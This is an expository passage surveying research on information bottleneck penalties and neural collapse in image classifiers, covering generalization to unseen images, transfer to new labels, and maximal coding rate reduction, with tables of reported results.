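*Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the bound of Alemi and colleagues on the whole rate with a conditional penalty like Fischer's, except that the class curves all have the same width and their centres form a simplex, whose size and orientation the network learns. The argument for using both is that a single weight on I(X;Z) cannot separately control how much the features keep about the class and how much they keep about everything else.

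Most of their classification tests used BloodMNIST, a set of small microscope images of blood cells in eight classes. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, averaged over ten runs.

| Training images | No penalty | Conditional penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,959 (all) | 92.9% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| 160 | 63.5% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| 32 | 45.3% | 46.5% | 48.7% |

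Limiting the rate helped most with 160 training images, where accuracy rose by almost nine points. With the full set, it rose by less than two. Nearly all the gain in those two cases came from the conditional penalty, and the second penalty added less than half a point. With 32 images, the second penalty added about two points, but runs of the same method differed by two to three points.

The pattern was similar elsewhere. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR100, accuracy was 56.0% without a penalty, 57.8% and 58.0% with each penalty alone, and 58.0% with both. In the segmentation tests, where the network labels every pixel, both penalties together always gave the best overlap with the correct outline, usually by a small margin over the better single penalty. With only eight training images of glands in colon tissue, the conditional penalty alone lowered the overlap from 0.60 to 0.54, while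 the combination raised it to 0.61.

The theory gives a reason to expect little from the second penalty in classification. There the conditional penalty uses the label itself, and with exact mutual information, weights β₁ on the whole rate and β₂ on the superfluous part have the same solutions as a single weight

β = (β₁ + β₂)/(1 + β₂).

In the test with 160 images, Zhang and colleagues used β₁ = 0.0003 and β₂ = 0.0027, equivalent to β = 0.00299. Their comparison network, which penalised only the whole rate, used β = 0.003. The two networks were therefore trained on almost the same bottleneck problem, so any difference between them must come from the approximate bounds, the simplex of class centres or the course of training.

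Part of the benefit may not depend on the rate. Center loss, an older method with no rate term, pulls each image's features towards the average of its class. With 160 images it reached 68.9%, against 71.3% for the two penalties in the same five-run comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that the penalties help when labelled images are scarce, but they did not estimate mutual information, so their results do not show how many bits the networks kept.

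## Tests on unseen images and new tasks: what a label-only code loses

Papyan and colleagues measured neural collapse on training images, as did most later studies. But people use classifiers on new images, and they often reuse the features to predict labels the network wasn't trained on. Features that are a perfect code for the training labels can fail at both.

### Lossless on the training set, lossless on new images

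Prediction is lossless when H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X), but both entropies depend on where the images come from. In the training-set version of the condition, X is a random training image and Y is its recorded label. In the population version, X is a new image from the same source.

Training images rarely repeat, so H(Y|X) is zero on the training set even if half the labels are wrong. The training-set condition therefore requires only that no two training images with different recorded labels share a feature value. It doesn't restrict the features of new images.

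Suppose each of the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images gets one of ten labels at random, and a network memorises these labels until its features collapse completely. The features then carry 3.32 bits about the recorded labels and no superfluous information, so they are an optimal code on the training set. They carry only about 0.001 bits about the images' true classes, because random labels match true ones only by coincidence. A dog and a truck with the same random label have identical features. If the network also maps new photographs to the same ten feature vectors regardless of content, it fails the population condition for the true classes.

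### Collapse with random labels

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, replaced every CIFAR10 training label with a random one and trained ResNet18 networks and four-layer fully connected networks of different widths. Networks that were wide enough memorised the labels with zero training error and showed neural collapse. Wider networks tended to have lower training error and features that clustered more tightly within each class.

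This result is expected under the unconstrained features model, which contains no images, so its predictions cannot depend on whether the labels fit them.

Even when the labels are correct, collapse does not determine test accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18 on MNIST and CIFAR10 with three optimisation methods. All three produced collapse, but their test accuracy differed notably.

Random labels also affect the earlier layers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks trained on true and random labels. The inner layers had low rank with true labels, meaning that they acted along few independent directions, and much higher rank with random labels. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) adds data augmentation to random-label training. The earlier layers then still learned features useful for the true classes, and only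 the last layers fitted the random labels. In such a network, the information about the true classes disappears in the last layers, where researchers usually measure collapse.

Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) found in *Memorization-Dilation* that when only some labels are wrong, memorising the mislabelled images weakens the collapse, so the features in each class cluster less tightly.

### Do the features of new images collapse?

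Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, defined a strong and a weak form of collapse on new images. Under strong test collapse, the features of every new image fall on the point for its most probable class. Under weak test collapse, they fall on one of the K class points, possibly the wrong one. When the input determines the label, strong test collapse gives the lowest-rate features that lose no label information over the population, with a rate of H(Y). Weak test collapse limits the rate to log₂ K, but the features may hold no information about the label.

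Both definitions require collapse for every size of training set, so a network with strong test collapse would need to yield the best possible classifier after training on as few as ten examples. Hui and colleagues consider this impossible in practice. A more useful question is how much the features of each class cluster together on new images.

One study trained three architectures on each of five datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10, SVHN and STL10) for 80,000 steps without data augmentation. It divided the spread within classes by the spread between class means, as Papyan and colleagues had done. On test images, this ratio did not become negligible in any setting, and it was much larger than on training images. Even on training images, it was not always close to zero for CIFAR10, SVHN and STL10.

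When Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR10 images, larger training sets made the features of each class cluster more tightly on test images but less tightly on training images. They expect the training classes to collapse at every size if training continues indefinitely. A 2021 paper by Galanti, György and Hutter had reported that collapse carries over to new samples. Hui and colleagues reply that the paper does not show this for a fixed number of training examples, which their definition requires.

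More recent work finds that accurate networks may not collapse even on their training images. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a network with log loss for 600 passes through the data. It fitted every training image by the tenth pass, but its ratio of within-class to between-class spread never fell below 0.076, and the threshold for collapse was 0.01. Rupa had to switch to squared error to reach collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also warns that collapse may not occur in standard training.

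Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, added a loss term that kept the features of each class spread out in networks trained on CIFAR10, and test accuracy stayed the same. Networks pushed towards neural collapse did no better than networks pushed away from it. This fits their grokking result, in which collapse began before accuracy on new data improved.

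In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded only whether each unit's output was positive or negative, and penalized networks during training whenever two images of the same class had similar sign patterns. Training accuracy stayed high but test accuracy dropped sharply, which at first seems to contradict the earlier finding. However, their ordinary networks classified well while far from collapse, with more spread within classes than between them by the usual measure. The two results are compatible if images of a class need to resemble each other in feature space but don't need to share a single point.

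### Finer labels and new classes

If a network does collapse on new images, the loss for other tasks is easy to calculate. Suppose a network is trained to tell apart two groups of five CIFAR10 classes. Its fully collapsed features carry 1 bit, but identifying one of the ten classes takes 3.32 bits. As Hui and colleagues point out, no classifier using these features can exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes, because the features don't distinguish the five classes within a group. This is an example of the excess risk I(Y′;X|Y) that a label-only code incurs on a finer label.

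In a similar experiment, they trained a ResNet18 to label 20,000 CIFAR10 images from eight classes as "object" or "animal", saving copies of the network during training. They then fine-tuned all layers of each copy on 10,000 other images, using all eight class labels. For MNIST, they trained a small fully connected network to tell odd digits from even on 1,000 images, then to recognize all ten digits on 500 others. On both datasets, copies with tighter classes on the first task did worse on the second.

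This is decent evidence that long training on coarse labels can harm later use, but weaker evidence that collapse is the cause, because the copies also differ in how long they were trained. The MNIST test set had only 100 images, so one image changes accuracy by a percentage point. The 20% ceiling doesn't apply to fine-tuned networks, since their earlier layers may still hold information that the last layer has lost.

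*Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) analyses a simple model in which training on a first task collapses the features to a single direction. If a second task depends on a direction whose cosine with the first is α, the features leave a fraction 1 − α² of the second task's variance unexplained. At α = 0.6 that is 64%, and more examples of the second task do not reduce it.

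Transfer can succeed in such models because features useful for different tasks are often correlated. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) varies the correlation between the features that matter for two tasks. With no correlation, a network trained on the first task drops everything the second task needs. As the correlation grows, the network uses more of the second task's features because they help predict the first task's label.

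*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a two-layer network represents new classes after one training step. Let β be the direction that separates two training classes and μ the average input of a new class. The learned part of the features depends only on the input's dot product with β. New classes for which β · μ is large form tight clusters. Two new classes on opposite sides of the boundary end up far apart, but two on the same side move closer together. If the network learned to separate cats from trucks, lions and tigers may both fall on the cat side and become harder to tell apart. For inputs perpendicular to β, training adds nothing to the network's random starting features.

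Yoo and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of cars, birds, products and other subjects. New classes usually clustered better when they came from the same domain as the training classes. Adding classes to the training set helped only when the added classes were related. The theory covers a single step, so it doesn't describe the late stage of training in which collapse occurs.

### A comparison of two layers

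The most detailed figures come from *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025). They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes. Each network had an encoder followed by a projector, two layers with frozen weights that encourage neural collapse. The encoder's training included a term that pushed neighbouring features apart. They then trained small classifiers on the frozen features of each part for eight other datasets, including flowers, aircraft and pets.

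In the table, a lower spread means tighter classes. The last column gives the share of images from other datasets that a detector wrongly accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

| Network and layer | Spread within classes | Error on its own classes | Average error on eight new datasets | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% | 87.6% |
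| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.76 | 20.1% | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 16.1% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-T, encoder | 5.77 | 33.9% | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-T, projector | 2.75 | 32.0% | 63.5% | 83.2% |

The projector, the more collapsed layer, was better than the encoder at predicting the network's own labels and spotting unfamiliar images, but much worse on new datasets. By the data-processing inequality, the projector cannot hold more information about any label than the encoder does, so its advantage on the original labels must come from making that information easier to use. It did worse on new datasets partly because Harun and colleagues designed it to impede transfer.

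The comparison with ordinary networks is a fairer test, and the gains were smaller. Error on the new datasets fell from 49.5% to 41.9% for VGG17 and from 49.4% to 47.7% for ResNet18, and barely changed for ViT-T. The gain for VGG17 depended on the type of normalisation inside the encoder. With the more common batch normalisation, the method's error was 52.0%, worse than the ordinary network's. The encoder's features were more tightly clustered by class in that version, which fits the collapse explanation, but normalisation affects much else in a network.

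Other recent work mostly supports this. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that limiting collapse during pre-training improves transfer. In its own audit of eight training runs, ending the training of an added simplex-shaped layer early gave about 0.4 points higher accuracy than training it to the end. The ImageNet32 features that Wang and Palmer reused on CIFAR10 also came from networks that had not collapsed on their own classes.

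Some studies link better transfer to collapse measured on the new task. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that pretrained models transfer better when their features already form tight classes under the new labels. Collapse under the old labels could still harm transfer, since features can be tight for one set of labels and spread out for another.

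### One subspace per class instead of one point

If future labels may divide the classes, a network should keep the structure within each class while still separating the classes. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, turned this into a training objective called maximal coding rate reduction. For m feature vectors of d numbers each, collected as the columns of a matrix Z, they estimate the bits per vector needed to record the features with error ε as

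R(Z, ε) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ).

The determinant is a product over perpendicular directions. A direction along which the features have an average square of λ contributes ½ log₂(1 + dλ/ε²) bits. The objective is the rate of all the features minus the average rate within each class:

ΔR = R(Z, ε) − Σ (m_j/m) R(Z_j, ε),

where Z_j holds the m_j features of class j. Training makes this difference as large as possible, so the features as a whole take up a lot of room while each class takes up little. The length of the features must be fixed, because longer features would raise ΔR on their own.

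Take two equally common classes, features of length 1 in four dimensions, and ε² = 0.5, so that d/ε² = 8.

| Arrangement | Rate of all features | Average rate within a class | Reduction ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite points | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Two perpendicular points | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| Two circles in perpendicular planes | 3.17 | 2.32 | 0.85 |
| Both classes on the same circle | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |

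With two perpendicular points, each of two directions has an average square of ½ and contributes 1.16 bits. Within a class, all the length lies in one direction, which contributes 1.58 bits. Spreading each class around a circle adds 0.74 bits to the rate within a class but 0.85 bits to the overall rate. Both rates rise because the logarithm has diminishing returns, so the same total length yields more bits when it is divided among more directions.

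Yu and colleagues proved the general result for features that lie in subspaces, which are lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts through the origin. If the feature space has enough dimensions, the best subspaces for different classes are perpendicular. If ε is also small enough, each class fills as many dimensions as it is allowed. In the example, however, raising ε² to 4 makes the two perpendicular points better than the two circles, with 0.08 bits against 0.06.

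ΔR is not the mutual information I(Z;Y), despite its name. Two opposite points, the simplex for two classes, identify the label perfectly and carry 1 bit about it, but their ΔR is zero because they lie on the same line. In 128 dimensions with ε² = 0.5, two perpendicular points have a ΔR of about 3 bits, although the label contains only 1 bit. The formula suits features that fill a subspace or follow a Gaussian distribution, but it counts bits poorly for features that lie at only a few points.

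For their main test, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with those 128 dimensions and that precision. The features of each class spanned more than ten dimensions. They then assigned random labels to part of the training set and measured accuracy on test images.

| Share of training labels corrupted | Log loss | Coding rate reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 86.1% | 89.7% |
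| 30% | 79.2% | 88.2% |
| 40% | 72.5% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 60.4% | 84.3% |

With half the labels corrupted, the coding rate objective's advantage over log loss was 24 points. A network trained on log loss has to fit every wrong label to lower its loss, whereas grouping a truck mislabelled as a dog with the real dogs improves the coding rate objective very little. But Yu and colleagues call the reason for the robustness an open question. The test used the original ten classes, so it doesn't measure whether the extra detail helps with new labels.

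Buchanan and colleagues develop the principle further in their 2026 book, which treats a representation as a form of memory. The same features should support classifying images, filling in their missing parts and generating new ones. By that standard, it is hard to dispute their verdict that collapsed features are too lossy, because nobody can reconstruct an image of a particular dog from a point that represents all dogs.

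### When the label is the only task

A label-only code loses nothing useful if the input determines the label and nobody will need any other label. It may even help, because a background that the features do not record cannot mislead the classifier. Harun and colleagues' results fit this argument, since their networks' projectors had lower error on the original classes and accepted fewer unfamiliar images. The controlled experiments fit it too, since Fischer's tighter limit on superfluous information helped more on the newer CIFAR-10.1 test set than on the original one.

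Discarding information helps on new images only if the network discards the right information, and collapse on the training set cannot guarantee that. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network can reach the minimum rate by recording only the ground. Its features will be lossless for the training labels, but it will misclassify a cow on a beach. Limiting the rate does not favour the animal over the ground, because recording either takes 1 bit.

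Keeping the detail need not add much error on the training classes, either. Harun and colleagues' networks, which kept varied features in the encoder and collapsed them only in the projector, had 0.3 to 0.8 points more error on those classes than ordinary networks. *Directional Neural Collapse* suggests why the increase can be small. Its condition requires collapse only along the directions that decide between classes. If a linear classifier separates cats from dogs along one direction, cats can vary by breed or pose along any perpendicular direction without crossing the boundary.
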